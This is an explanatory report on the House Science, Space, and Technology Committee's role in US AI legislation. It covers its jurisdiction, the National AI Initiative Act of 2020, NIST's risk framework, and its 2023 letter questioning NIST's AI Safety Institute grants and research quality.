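# The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee and US artificial intelligence legislation

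## What the committee controls and how its bills become law

The Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (House Science) is a standing committee of the United States House of Representatives. It writes legislation for most of the civilian agencies that fund and conduct federal research, and it oversees those agencies. The House created the committee on July 21, 1958, in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik the year before, according to the House Science Committee's *117th Congress Oversight Plan* (2021). Space is still a large part of its work.

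The committee matters to artificial intelligence policy mainly because it oversees two agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement science and voluntary standards and houses the federal center for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research, including research on AI. House Science can propose new programs at both agencies, rewrite existing ones and call agency leaders to testify. It has very little power over AI companies because of how the House divides work among its committees.

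### Jurisdiction

The House divides subjects among its committees in Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives*, which gives House Science fourteen. Those most relevant to AI are NIST, NSF, scientific research in general, and energy research, together with "all federally owned or operated nonmilitary energy laboratories". That last phrase covers the Department of Energy's research laboratories, which run some of the country's largest supercomputers. The list does not include AI or the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies. However, the committee claims OSTP in its own rules, and the American Institute of Physics profile *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* lists the office among the committee's agencies.

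Under a separate clause of Rule X, the committee reviews all federal laws and programs on nonmilitary research and development. In its 2021 plan, the committee interprets this as oversight authority that extends beyond its legislative jurisdiction. It can therefore question an agency about AI research under a law it has no power to amend.

Other committees hold the subjects on which a law regulating AI companies would most naturally rest. Energy and Commerce has consumer protection, communications and "interstate and foreign commerce generally". Judiciary has the federal courts, criminal law, copyright, patents and antitrust. Armed Services has military research, and Appropriations has spending. (Until 1958 the forerunner of Energy and Commerce also had NIST, then the Bureau of Standards. Had the House left it there, one committee would now hold both the standards agency and much of the power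 to make its standards binding.)

House Science can write a bill that directs NIST to develop a test for AI systems, but a clause requiring companies to pass the test would most likely belong to Energy and Commerce. House precedent generally bars a committee from reporting a bill on a subject that the House has not referred to it. This is why House Science's AI bills mostly fund research, set up programs and call for voluntary standards. Its main AI law, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, does the same. However, if the House refers a public bill to the wrong committee and nobody corrects the mistake, that committee in effect gains jurisdiction over the bill.

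### One AI bill, seven committees

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows how committees divide jurisdiction over a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 8516 on April 27. Its official purpose, "to make certain improvements relating to artificial intelligence", is vague because its 22 subtitles cover standards and testing, research, the government's own use of AI, workers and small businesses, deepfakes and fraud, and education. The bill went to House Science and six other committees, each for the provisions within its jurisdiction. The referral does not match provisions to committees, but most of the matches are easy to guess from the table of contents.

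| Committee | Provisions that probably explain the referral |
|---|---|
| Science, Space, and Technology | NIST's AI center; a national computing resource for AI researchers; NSF scholarships; an Energy Department AI research program |
| Energy and Commerce | Grants for research on generative AI in health care |
| Agriculture | Joint research by the Department of Agriculture and NSF |
| Oversight and Government Reform | A council of federal agencies' chief AI officers; training incentives in government contracts |
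| Education and Workforce | AI literacy in schools; protection of AI whistleblowers against retaliation |
| Judiciary | Lawsuits over intimate deepfakes; AI-assisted fraud and impersonation of officials |
| Ways and Means | A tax credit for employee cybersecurity education |

When several committees receive a bill, the Speaker normally designates one as primary, and that committee tends to take the lead. House Science comes first in this referral, which fits the prominence of NIST and NSF in the opening titles. The safety measures in those titles are all voluntary. The NIST center would support "voluntary best practices and technical standards", and a later section, also on the kind of work NIST does, would support voluntary tracking of AI vulnerabilities and incidents. The provisions that would create legal claims, which cover deepfakes and retaliation, fall under other committees' jurisdiction.

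### The subcommittees that handle AI

House Science has five subcommittees, and most AI business falls to three of them. Their jurisdictions appear in the Congressional Record's *Publication of Committee Rules* (2025).

The Research and Technology Subcommittee is the important one for AI. It covers NIST, NSF, OSTP, computing and technical standards. The formal rules do not mention AI, but House Science Committee Republicans list it on their website under the subcommittee's "emerging technology policy". The subcommittee also covers "tax, antitrust, regulatory and other legal and governmental policies" related to technological development. This does not add regulation to the committee's jurisdiction, because a committee cannot expand its own jurisdiction under House Rule X. In practice, the phrase allows the subcommittee to hold hearings on these policies.

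The Energy Subcommittee oversees the Energy Department's laboratories and science programs, and therefore the AI research the department does with its own computers. The Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee may look into anything within the full committee's jurisdiction, but the chair of the full committee must approve any investigation in the committee's name. Subcommittees may do general oversight without that approval.

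### From referral to signature

Most bills get no further than referral to a committee. Each committee receives many more bills than it can take up, and the chair chooses which ones get attention, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Although no rule requires it, the chair may start with a hearing, where witnesses from agencies, companies or universities discuss a proposal's merits.

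The most important step is the markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. House Science must publish the text at least 48 hours ahead, and a majority of the committee must be present for the final vote. Chairs rarely hold a markup if they expect to lose the vote. A favorable report, the committee's recommendation that the House pass the bill, is therefore good evidence that the chair supported the bill but fairly weak evidence that it will become law.

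Next, the majority party's leaders decide whether the bill reaches the House floor. Most bills that get there are considered under "suspension of the rules," which limits debate to forty minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. This procedure suits a research bill with support in both parties. A more contested bill usually needs a special rule from the Rules Committee, after which it can pass with a simple majority. Passage is harder in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the senators. Both chambers must agree to identical text before the bill goes to the president, who then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and seldom happens.

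A bill must complete all of these steps within one Congress, the two-year term that begins in January of each odd-numbered year. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of its bills, including H.R. 8516, will lapse if it has not become law by then. Its sponsors must then reintroduce it and start over at referral, even if a committee had reported it favorably.

### Authorization and appropriation

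Even a signed bill may not produce a working program. House Science writes authorizations, which are laws that set up a program and may name a sum for it. The Appropriations Committees separately write the appropriations that fund it, and they may provide less than the authorized sum or nothing. Under H.R. 8516, which uses the usual wording, NIST's director "shall establish" the AI center, but "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency can also run a program for years without a statute that requires it, using its general powers and annual funding, as with CAISI.

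Money that Congress appropriates may also go unspent. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026) describes the Trump administration's apparent withholding of NSF funds that Congress had provided. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, told the outlet that she wants legislation "more prescriptive on how money is spent". Deborah Ross of North Carolina, named as the Energy Subcommittee's incoming top Democrat in *Democrats pick new Science subcommittee leaders* (Cama, 2025), wants to leave agencies much less discretion. Tighter wording would make a violation easier to prove, but the courts would probably have to decide whether it would stop an administration already willing to hold back appropriated money.

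### What the majority controls and what the minority can do

The party with a majority in the House also has a majority on the committee and holds its chair. The Republican majority held 22 of the committee's 40 seats in the 119th Congress, according to Wikipedia's *United States House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*. The chair personally exercises most of the committee's power. The chair chooses the bills, calls the meetings, sets the subjects of hearings and decides which subcommittee, if any, gets a bill.

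The chair can also issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, must receive notice first and, "to the extent practicable", a consultation 24 hours ahead, but cannot block the subpoena. Committees can adopt stronger protections than this. Hudiburg (2025) notes in *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* that a committee's rules may require the chair to get the ranking member's agreement for some actions. House Science requires this agreement for assigning minority members to subcommittees and for calling a hearing or meeting on short notice, though in the second case the chair can instead win a majority vote of the committee.

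The minority keeps a set of smaller rights under the rules in the Congressional Record:

- Its members question witnesses in alternation with the majority, five minutes each, and can send written questions for ten days after a hearing.
- If most of them ask, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing.
- Any three members of the committee can force a recorded vote.
- Members who disagree with an investigative report can file dissenting views.
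- The ranking member directs one-third of the committee's budget, after shared administrative salaries, and may run a separate website.

That budget pays for staff who can investigate and publish, which may be worth more than the procedural rights. The minority can also write letters, but agencies and companies can often ignore them because the minority can't issue subpoenas. An election can make the letters harder to ignore. On November 12, 2026, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Press Releases*, Lofgren wrote to more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies about preserving their records. She was still in the minority, but her party had just won the House, and the recipients could expect a Democratic chair with subpoena power in January.

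### Leaders since 2013 and the 2026 election

| Congress | Dates | House majority | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113th–115th | January 2013 – January 2019 | Republican | Lamar Smith (R-Texas) | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D-Texas) |
| 116th–117th | January 2019 – January 2023 | Democratic | Eddie Bernice Johnson | Frank Lucas (R-Oklahoma) |
| 118th | January 2023 – January 2025 | Republican | Frank Lucas | Zoe Lofgren (D-California) |
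| 119th | January 2025 – January 2027 | Republican | Brian Babin (R-Texas) | Zoe Lofgren |

Some changes of chair followed election defeats. Babin replaced Lucas in 2025, however, because Republicans limit the terms of their committee leaders, according to *119th Congress*, a profile from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA).

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 election, and the law firm K&L Gates, in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), put their House majority at at least 250 of 435 seats. Party ratios on committees usually track those in the full chamber, so Democrats should have a comfortable margin on House Science once the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027.

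Lofgren announced her bid for committee chair the morning after the vote, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). Her first promise was to end what she called the politicization of science under Trump. She also called for "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", but she would need other committees, especially Energy and Commerce, to achieve this. She told FedScoop that her three legislative priorities would be AI, quantum technology and fusion energy.

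The party had not announced its choice by December 6, 2026. A party's steering committee first nominates members for committee posts, then the full caucus votes, and the House approves the result by resolution (Congressional Research Service, *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*). Democrats had picked Jeffries as their candidate for Speaker by November 18 (PBS News, *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first*, 2026), but he did not name a co-chair of the steering committee until December 2 (Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee*, 2026).

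Lofgren is the clear favorite. The caucus last chose her to lead the committee's Democrats in December 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on Being Selected*, 2024). But holding the senior post doesn't guarantee that she will be chosen. That same month, the caucus replaced David Scott, the Agriculture Committee's top Democrat, with Angie Craig (E&E News, *Huffman, Craig, Connolly secure top House committee spots*).

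## The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the laws around it

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 organized federal AI research, authorized about $6.3 billion for it over five years, and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It imposed no requirements on AI companies. The House Science Committee had earlier held hearings on AI, first under a Republican chair and then under a Democratic one, and the testimony included many of the ideas that became part of the Act and several that did not.

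### What witnesses asked for in 2018 and 2019

On June 26, 2018, while Lamar Smith chaired the House Science Committee, two of its subcommittees held a joint hearing largely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The witnesses disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive, according to the committee's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, thought AGI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all.

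Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, said that nobody could confidently rule out an earlier date. He said the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, and he expected this growth to last another five years. He also said that rapid change could go wrong if machines pursued goals that their operators had specified badly, or if malicious people subverted the machines. Eight years later, his forecast looks much better than the other one.

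Brockman mainly wanted the government to measure AI progress, so that policy could rest on forecasts instead of intuition. Persons recommended research on explaining AI decisions, along with regulatory "sandboxes" for trying out new products. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who appeared for the education nonprofit AI4ALL, wanted publicly funded research because she thought AI was too important for private interests alone to own. None of the three proposed binding safety rules for AI developers in their opening testimony.

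Smith spent part of his opening statement on another bill, the National Quantum Initiative Act, which the committee would mark up the next day. It became law that December and set up a coordinating office in OSTP, an advisory committee, and research programs at NIST, NSF and the Energy Department. The National AI Initiative Act later followed almost the same plan.

Exactly a year after the Brockman hearing, Eddie Bernice Johnson chaired a full committee hearing on AI's societal and ethical implications. Its record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains much more demanding requests.

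| Witness | Main requests | Result in the 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker, AI Now Institute | Impact assessments before organizations use AI; waivers of trade secrecy; disclosure of AI's role in decisions about consumers; whistleblower protection | None of these |
| Jack Clark, OpenAI | Regular government testing of AI, perhaps by NIST; better assessment tools; research that combines disciplines | Mostly there, but the NIST work is optional |
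| Joy Buolamwini, Algorithmic Justice League | Reports on which demographic groups federally funded studies leave out; a 0.5% revenue tax on six technology companies to fund independent research | No tax; NIST guidance on documenting the populations in a dataset |
| Georgia Tourassi, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Secure computing at the national laboratories for checking data and algorithms; attention to ethics from the start, as in the Human Genome Project | Laboratory computing for AI; fellowships in technology ethics |

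Jurisdiction explains much of the last column. A revenue tax belongs to Ways and Means, and most of Whittaker's proposals would have regulated companies, which House Science cannot do by itself. Whistleblower protection appears again in H.R. 8516, the 2026 bill that went to seven committees. The committee also wanted a bill that both parties could support. Jim Baird, the Indiana Republican who spoke for the minority, promised "bipartisan legislation to support a national strategy", and new duties for companies would have made that harder.

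At a committee hearing on AI and the workforce that September, experts again pressed members to put ethics and bias first (Nextgov, *Experts Urge Congress to Consider Implications of AI Bias and Human-Robot Interactions*, 2019).

### From H.R. 6216 to the defense bill

Johnson and Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020, with two more members from each party. In House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial* (2020), Lucas argued that the country would lose its "narrow global advantage" without a broad national strategy. House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists Amazon's cloud computing business among the bill's endorsers. Its support is unsurprising, since the bill offered research money and placed no requirements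 on the company. McLaughlin (2020), in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*, considered the bill Congress's most ambitious attempt so far to advance AI.

The bill never advanced past its referral to House Science, the last action listed in LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). Its contents became law through the annual defense authorization act, which attracts unrelated bills because Congress has passed it every year for decades. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, sat on both House Science and Armed Services. When Armed Services marked up the defense bill on July 1, she offered an amendment based on H.R. 6216, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative* (2020). The log from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) lists it in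 a batch of amendments, among items such as a briefing on who owns defense contractors.

President Trump vetoed the defense bill in December for reasons unrelated to AI. He wanted Congress to repeal the law that shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts, and he objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederates. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The override enacted House Science's main AI law, although the committee had never reported its own bill.

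### What changed on the way

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), the bill as introduced, contains the same sums for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department as the final text, available as AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021). Several other provisions changed, and those on safety and ethics mostly became weaker.

The biggest cut from H.R. 6216 was the ethics statement, which NSF and the Energy Department would have had 18 months to start requiring with research proposals. Applicants might have had to describe foreseeable risks to society and how to reduce them, and the agencies would have weighed the statements when choosing what to fund. The Act only requires the agencies to report to Congress on options for such a rule.

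The Act also loosened NIST's duties. Under the original bill, NIST "shall" support research on measuring AI systems, including their safety, robustness and resistance to attack. The Act changed "shall" to "may" for this research, which made the testing that Clark had asked for optional. NIST must still advance AI standards in general and support both a framework for reducing risk and standards for detecting bias. The optional clause, which also covers benchmarks for "safety assurance", is probably the closest the Act comes to a legal basis for the AI testing center that NIST opened in 2023.

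The law kept less of Brockman's forecasting proposal. The first bill listed forecasting AI's future capabilities as a subject for NSF grants, but the final text leaves it out. On this subject, the law only requires the advisory committee to advise the president on, among other things, "progress toward artificial general intelligence".

Some of the additions came from other bills. H.R. 6216 had called for a GAO study of the country's computing needs. The Act instead created a task force to plan a shared computing resource for researchers, an idea that Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had introduced that June in Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 7096* (2020). A pilot program for quick NSF grants on fast-moving topics, starting with AI, matches one in a Senate bill summarized by BillTrack50 (2020). The final text also gave the Initiative the purpose of coordinating civilian AI research with that of the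 Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It moved the advisory committee from the Energy Department to Commerce and added a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose topics include facial recognition. The Initiative now ends on January 1, 2031.

### The money

| Agency | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $868 million | $1,055 million | $4.80 billion |
| Energy Department | $200 million | $262 million | $1.15 billion |
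| NIST | $64 million | $94 million | $391 million |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | $10 million | none | $10 million |

These authorizations are only targets. It is hard to say how far Congress met them, because it funds NSF through broad research accounts and does not set aside money for this Act. NSF has said it spends more than $700 million a year on AI, which is below even the Act's first-year figure, though the two may not count the same projects.

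The last year for which the Act authorized funding ended on September 30, 2025. The programs continued, since Congress can keep funding an agency's work after a funding authorization expires. But the agencies can no longer cite a funding target in the Act when they ask for more money.

### Offices, committees and deadlines

The Trump White House opened the National AI Initiative Office in OSTP on January 12, 2021, less than two weeks after the override. The Act made the office a point of contact for agencies, companies and the public but gave it no control over agency spending. The law still requires the office in 2026. However, the White House's most important AI policies since it opened, such as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, have rested on the president's own authority.

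Most of the reports that the Act required came late:

| Requirement | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First report of the advisory committee | January 1, 2022 | 2023; Commerce did not appoint members until April 2022 |
| NIST's risk framework | January 1, 2023 | January 26, 2023 |
| Strategic plan for federal AI research | January 1, 2023 | May 2023 |
| National Academies study of AI and the workforce | January 1, 2023 | November 2024 |

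The delay probably mattered most for the workforce study. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Congress spent the first two years of public debate about AI and jobs without the report it had ordered.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) task force delivered its final plan for a shared computing resource in January 2023. NSF began a pilot a year later, and the CREATE AI Act would make the resource permanent.

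### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's framework is the Act's best-known product and the most directly relevant to AI safety. It is guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions. An organization first sets up policies and assigns responsibility ("govern"). It then works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), tests and tracks those risks ("measure"), and decides which to reduce, accept or avoid ("manage"). The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, and nobody checks whether an organization follows it.

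Much of this design comes from the Act, which called for a voluntary framework with common definitions for properties such as safety, security, fairness and explainability, and barred NIST from prescribing particular products. The resulting framework suits a bank reviewing its loan software at least as well as a laboratory training a frontier model. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024.

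States can give voluntary guidance some legal force. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers companies a defense if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar recognized framework. The Texas legislature built on a document that House Science had ordered.

In 2023 Republicans in Congress questioned whether the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights conflicted with the framework. Two years later, the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, still lists the revision among the agency's tasks.

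In this revision, NIST may drop misinformation, climate change and diversity programs, because the Act does not require the framework to cover them. The Act does require it to cover fairness and bias, so a version without them would conflict with the statute unless Congress amended it.

### The NSF institutes and the energy laboratories

The Act directed NSF to fund a network of AI research institutes. Each is a partnership of several organizations and receives an initial five-year award. An institute devoted to one sector, such as health or farming, must include work on ethics, safety and security. The others work on a general problem, such as trustworthiness.

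NSF announced its first seven AI institutes in August 2020, four months before the Act passed, so the law is only partly responsible for the network. It gave an existing program a statutory basis. The network reached 25 institutes by mid-2023 and kept growing under Trump. In July 2025, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub to connect them.

Before the Act, the Energy Department's laboratories already ran some of the world's fastest computers and used AI in physics, materials science and, as Tourassi told the committee, cancer research. The Act ordered the department to set up a department-wide AI research program, with safety and robustness among its topics, and to make its computers available for the work. The largest effort since then is the Genesis Mission, which the president created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to join the laboratories' computers,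 data and AI models into one platform for scientific research. H.R. 8516 includes a new Energy Department AI program, which would put Congress's own instructions for this work back into current law.

### IOGAN and the CHIPS and Science Act

The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, or IOGAN Act, deals with faked images, video and audio. A generative adversarial network trains two AI models against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them, until the fakes become convincing. These networks were the leading way to make deepfakes in 2019. The law directs NSF to support research on manipulated media and NIST to support research toward measurements and standards for detecting it. The NIST provision also covers "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content", so it applies to the newer methods that have since overtaken these networks.

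Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, introduced the House version of the IOGAN Act in September 2019 with Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee. The House passed it that December. Congress eventually passed the Senate's version as a standalone bill, and Trump signed it on December 23, 2020, the same day he vetoed the defense bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act. IOGAN was short, cost little, and had sponsors from both parties.

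At the 2019 ethics hearing, Stevens entered into the record a House resolution supporting guidelines for ethical AI. In September 2022, while NIST was still drafting its framework, she chaired a subcommittee hearing on managing AI's risks.

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 includes both subsidies for semiconductor factories and research legislation that House Science had worked on for more than a year. Its section on AI at NIST, available as Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 18937*, directs the agency to carry out the 2020 Act and expand its scientific staff and research facilities. The law also created an NSF directorate for turning research into technology and put AI on its list of priorities.

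The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funded semiconductor factories directly but left research funding to later appropriations, which fell far short of the authorized amounts. For fiscal 2024, the act authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, less than NSF had received the year before.

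## Oversight letters on federal AI safety work, 2023 to 2026

Members of House Science also try to influence AI policy by writing to the officials who carry it out. A letter has no legal force, but an agency has good reason to answer one from a chair who can subpoena its records. The committee's most important letter on AI safety went to NIST on December 14, 2023. Leaders from both parties questioned how the agency's new AI Safety Institute (AISI), the testing center now called CAISI, planned to fund outside research, and they questioned the quality of that research.

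### The AI Bill of Rights and the June 2023 hearing

Frank Lucas began his time as chair in January 2023 with a letter about who should write federal AI guidance. He and James Comer of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the Oversight Committee, sent 17 questions to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts*. They believed OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, nonbinding principles from October 2022, conflicted with the risk framework that NIST was about to publish. Lucas was also defending his committee's law. Congress had ordered NIST's framework in the 2020 Act, while OSTP had written the Blueprint on its own initiative. OSTP does not appear to have published its answers.

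The full committee held a hearing on AI on June 22, 2023. Lucas wanted "proper safeguards without overregulation", and Zoe Lofgren said regulation might be necessary but should leave room for innovation, according to the committee's official record. Two of the five witnesses were later involved in the argument over the December letter.

Rumman Chowdhury, an AI auditor then at Harvard, asked for independent researchers to be given access to companies' models and for people who probe those models for flaws to be legally protected. She also proposed a new federal technology body without regulatory powers. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, was more concerned with accidents and misuse involving the most powerful models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, included much of what Matheny proposed. The right-hand column comes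 from the order's text in the Federal Register (2023).

| Matheny's proposal in June | The executive order in October |
|---|---|
| Companies report very large training runs, such as those above 10^26 operations | Companies report on powerful "dual-use" models; the interim threshold is 10^26 operations |
| Cloud providers with federal contracts check who their customers are before training large models | Commerce proposes rules for cloud providers on identifying foreign customers |
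| Developers assess risks before training, and test large models before release | Developers report the results of their safety tests |
| NIST gets the resources to continue its work on the risk framework | NIST gets new tasks, most of them due within 270 days, but an order cannot appropriate money |

Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that senior RAND staff had given extensive input on the order, which helps explain the resemblance.

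Matheny had told the committee that all his proposals fell within its jurisdiction, but this was doubtful for the reporting rules. Biden based those rules on the Defense Production Act, which is under the Financial Services Committee's jurisdiction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* notes that some Republicans in Congress called this a misuse of the act. House Science's leaders focused on NIST instead. In December they praised its work on trustworthy AI and warned that the new tasks "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right".

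### What the six members wrote

Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the December letter. Lucas and Lofgren led it, and the chairs and ranking members of two subcommittees joined them: Mike Collins of Georgia and Haley Stevens of Michigan for Research and Technology, and Jay Obernolte of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina for Investigations and Oversight.

The members first complained about how NIST was choosing whom to fund. On November 2, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told committee staff that the agency planned to give two outside groups grants for AI safety research. Heather Vaughan, Lucas's spokesperson, told Politico that there had been no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on November 17 or in a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. The members asked for a briefing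 on how the institute would award its money.

The members also doubted the quality of the research. "Findings within the community are often self-referential", they wrote, and lacked the improvement that comes from expert criticism, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and that some organizations hid behind secrecy and gave no evidence for their claims. Developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", which was hard to reconcile with the 270 days in the order.

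The members wrote incorrectly that the executive order had established the AISI. The order does not mention an AI safety institute. It directs NIST to write guidelines, create benchmarks and help provide places to test AI. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute two days later as a way to carry out these duties, and Americans for Responsible Innovation says that it rested on the department's existing powers. The mistake was common, and Politico also made it. The distinction mattered in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order and the institute survived.

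### How the criticisms have held up

The footnotes cited an October 2023 RAND report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. According to DailyAI, the report concluded that language models could help people plan and carry out a biological attack. But RAND had published it partway through the study. In the finished experiment, published in January 2024, some teams planned attacks with a language model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

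However, that experiment tested 2023 models, and the risk looked more serious within two years. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies relied heavily on their own tests in making these decisions, so the complaint about outside review was still partly valid, even though the danger was no longer easy to dismiss.

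The letter also drew on a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models did no better than chance at some tasks until they reached a certain size, and then improved abruptly. If this is generally true, a dangerous ability could appear with little warning. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks.

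Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, and errors are independent, its chance of a perfect answer rises from about 0.1% (0.5^10) to 35% (0.9^10). On a graph this looks like a sudden new ability, but the skill improved gradually.

That criticism was sound for many of the published examples, but a regulator could still be surprised by a sudden gain in a model's abilities. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right measure, since a computer program with one wrong line may not run.

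The members' charge of secrecy has held up well, though it fits AI companies better than the research groups they seem to have had in mind. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face made this point in a WIRED article on the letter, partly preserved in AIPressRoom's *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*, saying of commercial models, "We can't improve what we can't measure." In August 2024, the AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release, and it published its first such test, of a Claude model, that November. This was much sooner than the years the members had suggested, but the tests were early attempts, not the settled evaluation suites they had in mind.

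### RAND and NIST's research awards

The members did not name the two groups that NIST wanted to fund. Politico identified RAND as one, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional at a large technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny this and would not identify the other group. Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, and RAND did not respond.

Both sources told Politico that members and staff were uneasy about RAND's focus on existential risk and its money from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often make preventing catastrophes a priority. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. (It later gave another $6 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's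 *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.)

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. It would not say whether its staff had mentioned RAND on November 2. It confirmed to WIRED that it had received the letter and would reply "through the appropriate channels". On December 19, NIST asked the public for advice on testing AI models, but outsiders could not tell whether the letter had prompted the request.

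In September 2024, NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a center on AI measurement. The money came from NIST's existing measurement science grant program, which publishes a notice inviting applications. This addressed the complaint about public notice, but the program covers most of NIST's research and was not a competition for AI safety work. The grant also supported NIST's AI Innovation Lab rather than the AISI. In March 2025, NIST (2025) published a request for information from possible AISI contractors and said that a competitive procurement might follow. NIST does not appear to have announced any AISI award to RAND.

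The letter probably helped push NIST toward open competition, since the agency began talking about a competitive process within days. But without NIST's internal records, it is impossible to rule out that the agency would have done the same anyway.

### Was the letter fair?

The letter's stronger complaint was about the awards. RAND had helped write the order that gave NIST its new work, and NIST was apparently about to pay RAND to do some of it without letting anyone else apply. Matheny was also a trustee with a say in choosing the board of Anthropic, whose models the AISI was going to test. None of this shows that RAND would have done poor work, but a public competition would have been an inexpensive way to find out whether another group could do better.

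Chowdhury supported the letter for a different reason. She told Politico that people could present political views in scientific language and so take control of how AI governance is defined, "based on what we decide is the most important ...". On this view, a small grant for designing tests can shape regulation for years.

In NIST's defense, it had nine months, little money and few specialists. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told WIRED that the pressure for quick answers to long-term problems made the agency's job extremely difficult. A full competition would have taken up some of those months. Peer review is also slow, and AI researchers often publish before it, whether or not they work on safety. RAND, the members' own example, published a result that weakened its earlier warning, which shows that a group can correct itself in public.

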